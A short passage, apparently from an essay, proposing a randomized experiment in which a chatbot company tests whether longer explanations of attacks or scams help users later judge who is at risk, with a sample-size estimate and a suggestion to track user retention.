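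No one knows whether the extra 20 seconds do any good, but it would be cheap to find out. A chatbot company could give each version to a random half of the people who ask about an attack and agree to take part. A month later, it would show them all a headline about a different scheme and ask them to explain, without AI help, who was in danger and why. If 40% of the short-answer group answered correctly, the company would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in the other group. It should also record how many people in each group came back to the chatbot, since a company worried about losing users would want to know that first.
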